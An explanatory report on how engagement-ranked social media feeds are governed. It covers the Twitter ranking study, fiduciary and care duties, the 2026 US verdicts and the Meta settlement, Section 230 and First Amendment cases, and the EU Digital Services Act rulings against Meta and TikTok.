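In a body-image feed, a recommender can confuse videos that promote eating disorders with videos about recovery, so a person looking for support may get material that could contribute to a relapse. People who have been through recovery could help engineers tell the two apart. They could also propose a better measure of success than viewing time, such as how rarely a harmful video reaches someone who has asked for help.

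Turning such advice into software is difficult. Researchers asked employees of Kiva, a site for small loans, what would make a recommendation fair, and got many different answers. Engineers then have to express these ideas as formulas, and may lose distinctions that seemed too obvious to mention. One remedy is to take the formulas back to the people concerned, as other researchers did in focus groups on social media and dating sites. But even specialists find evaluation measures hard to interpret, and no workshop can represent a billion users. Ekstrand and colleagues therefore expect the approach to start with small systems.

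Other proposals give control to larger groups. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) suggests letting communities design and publish their own feeds, and holding a "daily algorithm ballot" in which users vote on temporary priorities, such as boosting local news. Voting would give users influence over a shared goal, which a personal slider cannot do. It would help the woman with the diet videos less, since most voters do not have her problem and might vote for more fitness content.

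Companies can also invite people to workshops to improve their own image, which critics call "participation-washing." Designers cannot prevent this by themselves, because only the company can promise to act on what participants decide. If it asks former patients to choose a measure of success but keeps ranking by viewing time, it has only consulted them, no matter how many workshops its designers ran.

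## What firms are said to owe users, and the case in American courts

Critics make their largest demands of firms, because a firm that keeps ranking by viewing time can undo much of what its designers build. They ask for four things. Disclosure would require TikTok to tell the public what its ranking rewards. A better objective would bring the ranking closer to what the woman with the diet videos says she wants. Under a duty of loyalty, TikTok could not use what it knows about her against her interests. Under a duty of care, it would have to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, and pay compensation if it failed to. A firm can meet one of these demands and neglect the rest. TikTok could, for instance, publish every detail of its formula and still fill her feed with diet videos.

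### Disclosure

Outsiders have learned much of what they know about feeds from leaks, volunteers and automated accounts. Mozilla's *Building a more responsible recommending ecosystem* lists what firms should publish themselves on one easy-to-find page, including the system's general design, the goals and metrics that each of its models optimises, the most important signals, the criteria for favouring certain sources, and the ways users can influence their recommendations. Firms would also log every change.

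Mozilla also wants figures on demotion, which means showing a post to fewer people although it breaks no rule. *Moving Toward More Responsible Recommendations* (Gahntz, 2023) points out that firms usually publish their rules for removing posts but say little about the posts they demote. TikTok, for example, has said that it interrupts runs of extreme fitness videos. Mozilla's proposal would require it to define that category and report how many videos fell into it and how often people still saw them. Researchers could then check whether the interruptions have much effect.

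Users cannot learn from a public document why they are seeing a particular video, so Mozilla asks firms to explain each recommendation, naming the main signals and pointing to the relevant controls. It also wants firms to give qualified researchers data and let them run tests on the recommender, and it wants independent auditors to publish their findings. It calls for legal protection for researchers who collect their own data, because platforms can currently sue them for doing so.

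Mozilla asks for signals and goals but does not mention weights. A list of signals would not reveal a change like the one in the earlier example, where new weights alone moved the diet video from first place to last. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) asks for weights, along with the metrics firms use to judge their product teams. Those metrics matter because a team whose bonuses depend on longer sessions will tend to find ways to lengthen them, whatever the published goals.

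Firms object that spammers would study the weights and exploit them. That is a good reason to keep spam-detection rules secret, but a weaker one for hiding how much watching counts compared with liking, because professional creators already work hard to find that out while ordinary users have to guess.

### A better objective

Firms have a reasonable argument for ranking by engagement, which is that people often misreport what they want. If a man tells a survey that he would like more documentaries and then watches comedy for an hour, his viewing may be better evidence of his tastes than his answer. Economists call preferences shown by choices revealed preferences, and those expressed in words stated preferences. Cobbe (2022), in *Regulating Recommending*, replied that a firm selects what it expects to produce the most engagement, which often overlaps with what people want to see but is not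 the same thing.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured the overlap on Twitter. They recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they rated the emotions its author expressed and those they felt, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If the tweet was political, they also said whether it was hostile to the other side.

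The table gives the average difference between the ranked tweets and the chronological ones, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings vary.

| Measure | Ranked compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader wants such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
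| Reader wants such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

If ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 means the average ranked tweet was angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. A difference of 0.06 is barely noticeable.

People slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, which partly supports the firms. But they preferred the chronological selection for political tweets, even though Twitter's own tests had found that ranking made people spend more time on the site. Time spent was therefore a poor guide to whether people wanted the political tweets they got.

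Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranked tweets by stated preference. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed about as common. Asking people what they want can therefore produce a calmer but more one-sided feed. A platform with millions of posts might avoid this by finding civil posts from the other side, which a pool of twenty tweets may not have contained.

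The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter's users in general, and they rated tweets at a single point in time, so the results can't be assumed to apply to diet videos on TikTok. But the experiment does establish that what users engage with on a large commercial platform can differ from what they say they prefer, which refutes the claim that time spent is the same as value to the user.

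*Better Feeds* proposes that firms aim for long-term user value, meaning outcomes that match what people want on reflection. Every platform would offer at least one feed with this aim, and minors would get it by default. Firms would also have to run long holdout tests, withholding design changes from a random group of users for a year or so and comparing that group with everyone else. A two-week test might show that a change increases viewing, while the holdout could show that it also leaves more people regretting the time they spent.

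If a firm measures long-term value by counting how many people still use the app after a year, it can't distinguish someone who cannot stop from someone who is delighted. It might count the woman with the diet videos as satisfied every year. Surveys that ask whether people are glad of what they saw would identify her, but the firm would also have to give the answers enough weight in the ranking.

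Cobbe wanted the law to go further and make firms put other priorities ahead of engagement. Firms would have to exclude some material from recommendations, including posts that promote eating disorders, though people could still upload and find it. Firms that repeatedly failed would lose the right to recommend users' posts at all. Cobbe accepted that detection is difficult and that doubtful posts should stay in recommendations. Excluding such material would do little about a feed of lawful diet videos that are each harmless alone. Changing the system's objective could help, because it would no longer count every completed view as a success.

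### Loyalty

Better objectives can cost firms money. In the invented example, the woman has a 0.70 chance of finishing the diet video and a 0.35 chance of finishing the pottery lesson. A firm that replaced such a video with such a lesson a million times would lose about 350,000 completed views and some of the advertising revenue from them. A duty of loyalty would settle in advance whether the firm's interests or the user's prevail when the two conflict.

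The legal scholar Jack Balkin made the best-known proposal in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). A fiduciary, such as a doctor or lawyer, has a legal duty to act in someone else's interest. Patients tell doctors things they would tell few others, and they can rarely judge the treatment themselves. Balkin argued that people depend on digital companies in a similar way, because they hand over sensitive data and cannot see what happens to it. He proposed duties less strict than a doctor's. A social network could still sell advertising, but it could not invite people's trust and then use their data to betray them.

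Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). A platform that sells advertising earns more the longer its users stay, whereas a doctor earns nothing extra by keeping a patient waiting. Directors of a company incorporated in Delaware, as Facebook was, also owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders. Khan and Pozen concluded that a strict duty to users would bring directors into conflict with their shareholders, while a mild one would leave the business model unchanged and make it look more trustworthy than it is. They also worried that the proposal would distract lawmakers from structural remedies such as competition law.

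*A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), by Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, defends a duty that would forbid firms to process data or design products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. If legislators write that duty into law, directors have to obey it whatever shareholders would prefer, because shareholders are entitled only to profits that the company can make lawfully. The same reasoning applies to spending on fire exits that the law requires.

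That seems to resolve the legal conflict. The commercial conflict remains, because a firm that loses 350,000 views by being loyal has a strong incentive to interpret loyalty narrowly, and users cannot see when it does. Richards and Hartzog's *Legislating Data Loyalty* (2022) partly addresses this by supplementing the general duty with specific duties on data collection, personalisation, gatekeeping, persuasion and mediation. A rule on personalisation could, for example, forbid a firm to use signs of an eating disorder to choose what a user sees, except to protect her. An inspector could check the firm's records for compliance with that rule. A general duty to act in her best interests is much harder to check, especially when she enjoys fitness videos but also thinks she watches too many.

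### Care and the Los Angeles verdict

The duty of care has advanced furthest in court because negligence law already requires companies to take reasonable care, so plaintiffs can invoke it without a new statute. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent towards a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., or Kaley. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health.

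Her lawyers concentrated on the apps' design, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). They had to avoid blaming the posts and videos she saw, because a federal law protects platforms from liability for other people's content. Their main examples were autoplay and infinite scroll, a feed with no natural place to stop. They argued that such features lead people to use the apps for longer and less intentionally. The companies objected throughout the five-week trial that questions were straying into content.

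Meta's lawyers attributed Kaley's difficulties largely to a turbulent home life, and the company said that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". YouTube argued that it is not a social media platform, as ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported.

The jury found that both companies' negligence was a substantial factor in causing her harm. Under California law, a substantial factor need not be the only cause, so Meta could be right that her problems had many causes and still be liable. It would not be liable if she would have suffered the same harm without its negligence. The jurors had to judge causation for one person, on the balance of probabilities. Their verdict is not evidence about teenagers in general, and it does not settle whether clinicians should call heavy use of these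 apps an addiction.

The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, or $4.2 million and $1.8 million of the total. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had settled before the trial for undisclosed sums. In June the judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and in July Meta and YouTube filed notices of appeal.

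Six million dollars is trivial to either company. But there are thousands of similar lawsuits, and if 2,000 plaintiffs won the same amount, the bill would be $12 billion. The threat of such a bill could lead the companies to change their designs even though the jury did not order them to.

The theory that won in Los Angeles fits the body-image feed poorly. Autoplay may have kept the young woman watching, but her complaint is about which videos came next. If a lawyer told a jury about the diet videos, the companies would object that the harm came from content. American plaintiffs have so far managed to apply the duty of care mostly to how long people stay on an app, and much less to what the ranking selects for them.

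### The states' cases against Meta

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico found that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety. It set a penalty of $375 million, which Meta said it would appeal.

A larger case followed in August, when California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went to trial against Meta in federal court in Oakland on behalf of many more states. They alleged that Meta had designed features to addict children, hidden the risks from the public, and collected data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. Meta denied the allegations but agreed in the trial's second week to pay up to $17 billion over ten years and to change Facebook and Instagram for users under 18. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, approved the settlement within hours, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*.

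The settlement covers 47 states. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) does not list Florida, New Mexico or Texas. Private lawsuits continue. Ortutay and Chan (2026) put Meta's 2025 revenue at $201 billion in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, so the payments would average less than 1% of a year's revenue. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, told NPR that the sum was "not exactly pocket change, but it's hardly a body blow".

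The changes to the apps may matter more. By default, users under 18 get two hours a day and cannot open the apps between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either limit. Meta must also silence notifications at night and during school hours, stop showing minors how many likes a post has, and answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. An independent auditor will have broad access to Meta's information and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. A court order forbids Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features. PPC Land (2026) reported that Meta's deadlines started running on 27 August.

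Meta had argued for years that it already gave families tools. It has separate accounts for teenagers that restrict messaging and content, and it says it has long tried to support parents. Child safety experts and former employees called the features largely cosmetic. Few users turned on Take a Break while it was off by default, which supports part of the critics' case. The settlement avoids this problem for time limits by applying them unless a parent intervenes.

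The agreement does not do the same for ranking. Minors can choose a feed without personalisation, but those who do nothing keep the personalised one. Meta also agreed to maintain and improve its controls on harmful material, including content about eating disorders, but none of the terms the attorney general's office listed changes what the ranking optimises for. A girl whose feed has shifted towards lawful diet videos could therefore keep seeing them for up to two hours a day.

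Relying heavily on parents also has a weakness. According to the Daily Journal, Gonzalez Rogers asked about ways around the parental controls and about teenagers whose parents are unwilling or unable to monitor their accounts. A parent who finds the limits a nuisance can quickly remove them, and the children with the least support at home may most need someone else to act.

Several terms depend on whether Meta's rivals accept similar conditions. If other large platforms do, the daily limit falls to one hour, the night-time block runs from ten in the evening to seven in the morning, and Meta pays more. Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, called on TikTok and YouTube to join, saying that the framework "will only work if all our peers join us", according to OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026). Meta would like its competitors to bear the same costs, but a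 teenager locked out of Instagram at eight in the evening probably will open TikTok. A contract with one firm can reward the others for joining but cannot oblige them to, and the judge questioned how likely the additional payments were.

### Immunity for other people's content

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, a federal law, shaped the Los Angeles trial. It forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A platform is therefore generally not liable for a user's defamatory post, whereas a newspaper can be liable for a defamatory letter it prints.

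Congress passed Section 230 before personalised feeds existed, and appeal courts disagree about whether it covers recommendations. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok's feed showed her a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech and that Section 230 did not protect it. The Fourth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), a suit over Facebook's alleged role in radicalising the gunman who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston. It reasoned that arranging other people's posts is part of what a publisher does.

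Lower courts have tried to separate design from publishing. In November 2023 Gonzalez Rogers considered each defect alleged in related injury cases and let plaintiffs pursue claims about poor parental controls and weak age checks. She held that Section 230 barred claims about ranking algorithms that promote compulsive use, and claims that platforms should have set default time limits or blocked use late at night. Less than three years later, Meta accepted default time limits and a night-time block in the settlement she approved. Engstrom observed that some of the changes would have been hard to achieve through legislation, and the same is true of litigation.

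Design and content are hard to separate. Autoplay would not hold anyone's attention if every video were dull, so its effect depends partly on the videos it plays. But the firm chooses to start the next video without being asked, and it would be odd to excuse every such choice because other people made the videos. Ranking is the hardest feature to classify, because it consists of choosing among other people's posts.

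### Ranking as protected speech

Firms also rely on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to regulate speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, had challenged both laws. The Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform expresses itself when it compiles a feed according to its own standards, much as a newspaper does when choosing which articles to run. Texas could not override those choices merely to achieve what it considered a better balance of views.

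Kagan wrote in the opinion that the Court was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online, with no regard to independent standards for content. This gap matters a great deal for recommender systems. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in a separate opinion, also doubted whether every algorithm expresses a human choice. Demoting posts because the firm considers them hateful is plainly an editorial decision, but recommending diet videos to a woman because she finished the last three may not be, since nobody at the firm wanted to tell her anything about diets.

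The firm could plausibly answer that somebody chose the weights, and that choosing to reward watching is a judgement about what makes a good feed. But the more a firm presents its ranking as its own expression, the more it looks like the speaker whom Section 230 does not protect, which is roughly how the Third Circuit reasoned in *Anderson*. Firms can reply, as the Fourth Circuit's decision allows, that publishers make editorial choices about other people's words all the time and that Congress meant to protect those choices. Claiming that ranking is expression is therefore compatible in law with claiming Section 230 protection. Both claims are harder to reconcile with the argument that engagement ranking simply gives people what they want, because a feed that only follows its users' preferences expresses little of the firm's own view.

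The four duties face different degrees of risk under the First Amendment. Negligence law applies to everyone, and a claim about autoplay need not concern any message. Balkin designed the fiduciary model partly with free speech in mind, since American law has long allowed the state to regulate what professionals do with their clients' information. A legal duty to adopt a better objective is more open to challenge. Cobbe distinguished between regulating what users say and regulating how platforms choose what to show, and considered the second less of a threat to free expression. After *Moody*, an American court might treat that choice as the platform's own speech, especially if the law names the subjects a feed must exclude.

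Courts can object even to disclosure requirements. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, sided with X against a California law that made platforms report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and extremism. The court thought the law forced companies to take positions on contested questions. A requirement that a firm publish the weight its formula gives to watching would probably be more likely to survive a challenge, because that number is a fact about the product and doesn't commit the firm to an opinion.

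### State laws on addictive feeds

California and New York have tried to regulate personalised ranking without targeting any particular subject matter. California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (2024) bars platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The term covers feeds that select or order posts using information about the user or the user's device, with exceptions such as posts from accounts the user follows. New York's SAFE for Kids Act (2024) has a similar rule for under-18s. It takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general completes the implementing rules, which she published in draft in September 2025.

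These laws go further than the settlement with Meta because they reverse the default. A Californian teenager would get a feed without personalisation unless a parent agreed to something else. This is more relevant to the drift into diet videos, because the feed would no longer be based on what she finished watching. It would also remove recommendations that many teenagers value, and a chronological feed has its own limits.

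NetChoice challenged California's Act, and in September 2025 the Ninth Circuit let the rule on feeds stand for the time being. The judges read *Moody* as leaving open whether personalised ranking is expressive. They thought the answer depends on how each platform's algorithm works, so a trade association could not settle it for all its members. But they blocked a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default, because it singled out a particular kind of content. A lower court had already blocked the Act's limits on notifications. Meta nevertheless agreed to both measures in the 2026 settlement with the states.

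The Ninth Circuit's reasoning pushed the firms to sue individually. In November 2025, Meta asked a federal court in California for a declaration and an order against the state's attorney general (Meta, 2025). To win on free speech, a firm in this position has to explain what its ranking expresses, with evidence about how its algorithm works and which human judgements went into it. That evidence would tell users more about their feeds than most firms have volunteered. Later plaintiffs could also quote the firm's account of its deliberate choices when asking a jury to hold the firm responsible for them.

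## Duties already in law: the EU's Digital Services Act

To win damages from Meta and YouTube, Kaley had to persuade a jury that their negligence had harmed her. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), EU regulators can act against a platform that hides a control the law requires or fails to look for a risk, even if nobody can prove that its feed harmed any particular user. The strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, YouTube and X. The European Commission, the EU's executive, is the main enforcer of these rules.

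Articles 25, 27 and 38 of the Act help users choose how a platform ranks what they see. Articles 34 and 35 impose duties on the platform that apply regardless of what users choose.

### Rules that equip users to choose

Article 27 covers online platforms in general. A platform must set out in its terms and conditions, in plain language, the "main parameters" of its recommender systems, including the criteria that most affect what people see and why some count more than others. It must also list any options users have for changing those parameters. If there are several options, users must be able to switch between them at any time, using a control they can reach directly and easily from the part of the platform where content is ranked.

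Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one option without profiling for each of their recommender systems. Article 25 forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The law firm DLA Piper's *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025) points out that the DSA's preamble describes dark patterns as practices that impair this ability "either on purpose or in effect", so a regulator need not prove that a firm meant to mislead anyone. The proposed Digital Fairness Act contains a wider ban on deceptive design.

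These rules leave firms considerable discretion. For example, Article 27 does not require them to publish numbers. If the firm in the earlier example of three invented videos cut the weight on watching from 10 to 5.2, just above the 5 it gives to liking and sharing, the diet video would score 3.79 and the comedy sketch 3.84, so the sketch would move into first place. A notice that "watching matters most" would be true before and after the change, so a user could not detect the change by reading it.

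Article 27 requires a firm to disclose the options it already offers and make them easy to reach, but not to create new ones. Article 38 adds only the requirement to offer a feed without profiling. TikTok could apparently remove its "Not Interested" button and still comply with both articles. The woman with the diet videos would then have the right to turn off personalised ranking, but TikTok would not have to offer her a personalised feed with fewer diet videos.

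The user also carries most of the burden. The firm has to write the explanation and build the switch, but the user has to learn that the switch exists, decide whether she wants it, and accept whatever she loses by using it. If she does nothing, she keeps the profiled feed.

### Rules that bind firms whatever users choose

Articles 34 and 35 apply only to the very large services. A firm must identify and assess the "systemic risks" that arise from the design, functioning and use of its platform, including risks to elections, fundamental rights, minors and people's physical and mental well-being. It must do this at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The assessment must consider how the firm's recommender system affects them. The firm must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks, such as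 changing the interface or the recommender. An outside auditor, whom the firm chooses and pays, checks its compliance every year.

Here the firm and the Commission are responsible, and the Commission must judge whether the firm has done enough. In principle, a user who never opens a menu gets the same protection as one who tries every setting. A firm that offers a control meets the duty only if the control also reduces the risk.

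The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds little to the DSA's duties on recommender systems. It bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques, or exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty, in ways that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. A recommender could in theory fall under that ban, but an authority would have to show both the distortion and the likely harm. Most of the Act's detailed duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software for sorting job applications. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to put the recommender systems of very large social media platforms on that list, but negotiators left them off the final version. Fabbri discusses their absence as a possible missed opportunity. For now, Europeans who want to complain about a feed will usually have to rely on the DSA.

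### How three platforms applied Article 27

Expressions such as "main parameters" and "directly and easily accessible" need interpretation. In *Auditing Recommender Systems for User Empowerment in Very Large Online Platforms* (2025), Fabbri and Ludovico Boratto, a computer scientist at the University of Cagliari, examined how firms had interpreted them. They analysed the audit reports and systemic risk reports for Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, and compared the signals and controls disclosed in the Instagram and TikTok reports for each type of recommender.

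They concluded, in Fabbri's later summary, that the firms had offered no substantive interpretation of the legal requirements and had drifted towards minimal compliance. A firm complies minimally if it provides a page that lists signals and a setting somewhere in the app, without checking whether users can find or understand them. Even the page was sometimes incomplete. Until an update in March 2025, Facebook's public description of the system that selects notifications had a blank where the main parameters should have been.

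An analysis of reports can only cover what firms and their auditors chose to write down. This is a weakness of the regime as much as of the study, because outsiders depend heavily on the same documents. The Dutch ruling contradicted one of them, EY's audit of Meta's non-profiling option.

Fabbri and Boratto proposed a fuller standard. Platforms would give users a choice of algorithms, with detailed but proportionate controls, and would also make sure that recommendations are diverse and come from authoritative sources. The choice and controls are similar to what Fabbri later built into the short-video platform with three levels of control. The requirements for diversity and authoritative sources are harder to reconcile with user agency, because somebody has to decide which sources are authoritative, and some users don't want diversity, such as those who only want comedy.

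### *Bits of Freedom v Meta*

The most detailed ruling on these articles came from a lawsuit by Bits of Freedom, a small Dutch digital rights group. In April 2025 the group and several other European organisations complained to the Irish regulator, which supervises Meta because the company's EU subsidiary is in Dublin. They said Meta prevented people from making a non-profiled feed their default. According to *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right* (Golunova, 2025), Meta refused the group's demands, talks failed, and Bits of Freedom went to the District Court of Amsterdam. It used summary proceedings, a fast procedure for urgent matters, because the Netherlands was to hold elections on 29 October.

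The group made four complaints. The non-profiled feed was hard to find; on Instagram, according to Bits of Freedom (2025), Meta had put it behind the app's logo. The apps kept returning to the profiled feed, for instance when a user moved from the home page to Reels, the section for short videos. Users could not make their choice permanent. Those who switched got a more basic version of the app, without direct access to their messages.

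On 2 October 2025 the court ruled against Meta. Article 27 does not expressly say that a user's choice must last, but the court reasoned that it should. Someone who selects the non-profiled feed has taken an active step and has probably thought about it. If they then tap on Reels, they want to watch short videos, and the court did not find it plausible that they were deliberately choosing to return to profiling. Meta was therefore cancelling a considered choice when the user had done nothing to justify that.

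The court also held that having to choose repeatedly leads to "choice fatigue", which interferes with users' autonomy seriously enough to make the design a dark pattern under Article 25. A person who can find the switch, understands it and wants to use it may still give up by the twentieth time, and Meta would then count her in its figures as a user of the profiled feed.

The judge found that the hidden option was not directly and easily accessible on the home page of Instagram's Android app, in Instagram's Reels, or on Facebook's home page and Reels. The court took as its model Meta's own comments sections in both apps, where users could simply press "For you" or "Latest". It also found that letting people search for videos without profiling did not count as offering a non-profiled version of Reels.

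Meta had two weeks to make the option easy to reach on those screens and to preserve people's choices, or pay €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. The order covered only users in the Netherlands. The court made no order on the missing functions because Bits of Freedom had not asked for one.

Meta argued that any measures should lapse after the election and that it would need six to twelve months to implement them. Fabbri observes that, together, these arguments would have left Meta with nothing to do. The changes took just over three months. The order's two-week deadline was also unrealistic, and on 28 October the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) suspended the order until the end of the year.

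Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026 for all but about 4% of users, who had to wait until mid-March while it fixed bugs. By then it had withdrawn its main objections to the ruling. It still denied breaking the DSA but said it would argue the point in full proceedings, so the appeal judges mostly had to decide whether the case was urgent and how large the penalty should be. On 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) found that the case remained urgent after the election because the claims aimed to stop a continuing breach and protect users' freedom to gather information.

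That freedom is part of freedom of expression. American firms use free expression to argue against rules on ranking, but in Amsterdam it was a reason to let users turn the ranking off.

The judges rejected Bits of Freedom's argument that the small "v" beside "For You" in Instagram's iPhone app was too obscure a sign that there was another feed. They thought that people generally recognise a downward arrow as a menu. They also refused to set the maximum penalty at €100 million, as the group wanted. They raised it to €10 million, equal to roughly half an hour of Meta's 2025 revenue, because Meta would have reached the old limit within 50 days.

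Fabbri reports that Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly but will not reconsider the facts. Dutch users could lose their version of the apps if Meta wins, and other Europeans could have a precedent to cite if it loses.

The case also raises the question of who may enforce the DSA. Meta said that this was a job for the Commission and other regulators, not for national courts. Dutch ministers disagreed, telling parliament that the Act still allows claims in the civil courts, according to the government's official publications (Officiële bekendmakingen). EU Law Analysis (2025) considered the case law unsettled on whether private parties can enforce the Act. Brandstätter (2026) reported that national courts can force quick changes in their own country but may create inconsistent duties across countries. This has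 already happened on a small scale. After January, the court order let an Instagram user in Maastricht keep a chronological feed, but a user across the border in Belgium had no such order to rely on. The Commission could remove the difference by publishing an interpretation of Article 27, but Fabbri noted in July 2026 that it had not done so.

The ruling let users in the Netherlands choose their feed once instead of at every session. It left the profiled feed as the default and did nothing for people who want their recommendations personalised differently.

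### The Commission's findings against TikTok and Meta

In 2026 the Commission applied Articles 34 and 35 to the design of feeds. It issued three preliminary findings, which are provisional views that a firm has broken the Act. The firm can inspect the evidence and reply before the Commission makes a final decision.

In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found TikTok's addictive design in breach of the Digital Services Act (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). In July it made much the same case against Instagram and Facebook (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). Its finding of 6 November, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, concerned "rabbit holes", in which a feed fills up with one kind of potentially harmful material.

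| | TikTok, February | Meta, July | TikTok, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features at issue | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications, highly personalised ranking | The same features on Instagram and Facebook | Ranking that responds to interaction with more of the same |
| What the firm allegedly failed to assess | Compulsive use, including minors' use at night and how often people open the app | Compulsive use, including minors' use at night and the effects of optimising reels and stories | How the feed may lead people into rabbit holes about sadness, isolation or body image |
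| Measures the Commission considers too weak | Time tools that are easy to dismiss; parental controls that take time and skill | The same, plus tips and links on a separate "safety centre" page | TikTok's safeguards against rabbit holes |
| Changes sought | Disable features such as infinite scroll over time; effective breaks, including at night; adapt the recommender | Autoplay and infinite scroll off by default; effective breaks; a less engagement-oriented recommender | Changes to the "For You" feed |

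Each finding could lead to a fine of up to 6% of the firm's worldwide annual turnover. Meta's maximum fine would be about $12 billion, based on its 2025 revenue. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for revenue of $186 billion that year, so its maximum would be about $11 billion.

Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the February finding "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge it by every available means. TikTok also disputes the November finding, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). Meta usually answers such criticism by pointing to the tools it already gives families. The Commission considered those tools, including the ones that are on by default for teenagers, and thought users could dismiss them too easily.

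TikTok's own tests support the Commission on this point, because the default time prompt barely reduced teenagers' use. The law firm Schjødt's *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny* interprets the February finding as a demand to redesign core features instead of relying on optional controls. If that interpretation is upheld, the options a firm offers users under Article 27 will not be enough to meet its duties under Article 35.

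The November finding is the closest to the case of the woman with the diet videos. The Commission said that when somebody repeatedly watches or likes weight-loss videos, TikTok's system treats this as a positive sign of interest and recommends more. The woman might have been watching in dismay or during a relapse. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials described the finding as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender, and that one official said the investigation was "addressing a business model". Neither the Los Angeles case nor Meta's settlement with the American states went that far.

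The Commission can enforce Article 34 by investigating a plausible risk that TikTok causes eating disorders, without proving that it does. It will need better evidence under Article 35 to show that a particular change to the feed is proportionate.

By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced a final decision on any of the three findings. It was still investigating rabbit holes on Instagram and Facebook. On 3 December it issued another preliminary finding against Meta, over scam advertisements.

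### What TikTok measured about its own feed

Under Article 34, firms write the first account of the risks they create. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how TikTok's report for 2025 covers rabbit holes, which TikTok calls "Concentrated Content".

TikTok accepts in its report that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what a person sees, and that repeated viewing may harm well-being even if every video complies with the rules. But it rates concentrated content only as part of a category called "Online Engagement Risks", which also covers long sessions, comparing oneself with others and, for minors, dangerous challenges. TikTok rates the whole category medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. If TikTok became much better at removing dangerous challenges, the category's rating could improve even if the woman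 saw just as many diet videos.

For adults, the report attributes risks partly to "the way some Adult Users use the Platform". She did watch the videos, so this is partly true. But Article 34 requires TikTok to assess how the recommender's design contributes, and Isola found little information on what TikTok shows people after they watch a first video, or on whether the videos become more extreme.

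TikTok's main safeguard is a set of models that break up runs of similar videos. In its report, TikTok does not say how much repetition the models allow, only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". To support the lower rating, TikTok cites how many videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that this is the wrong evidence, because the safeguard deals with videos that break no rule. TikTok also reports how many people adopt its user controls, but not what effect they have.

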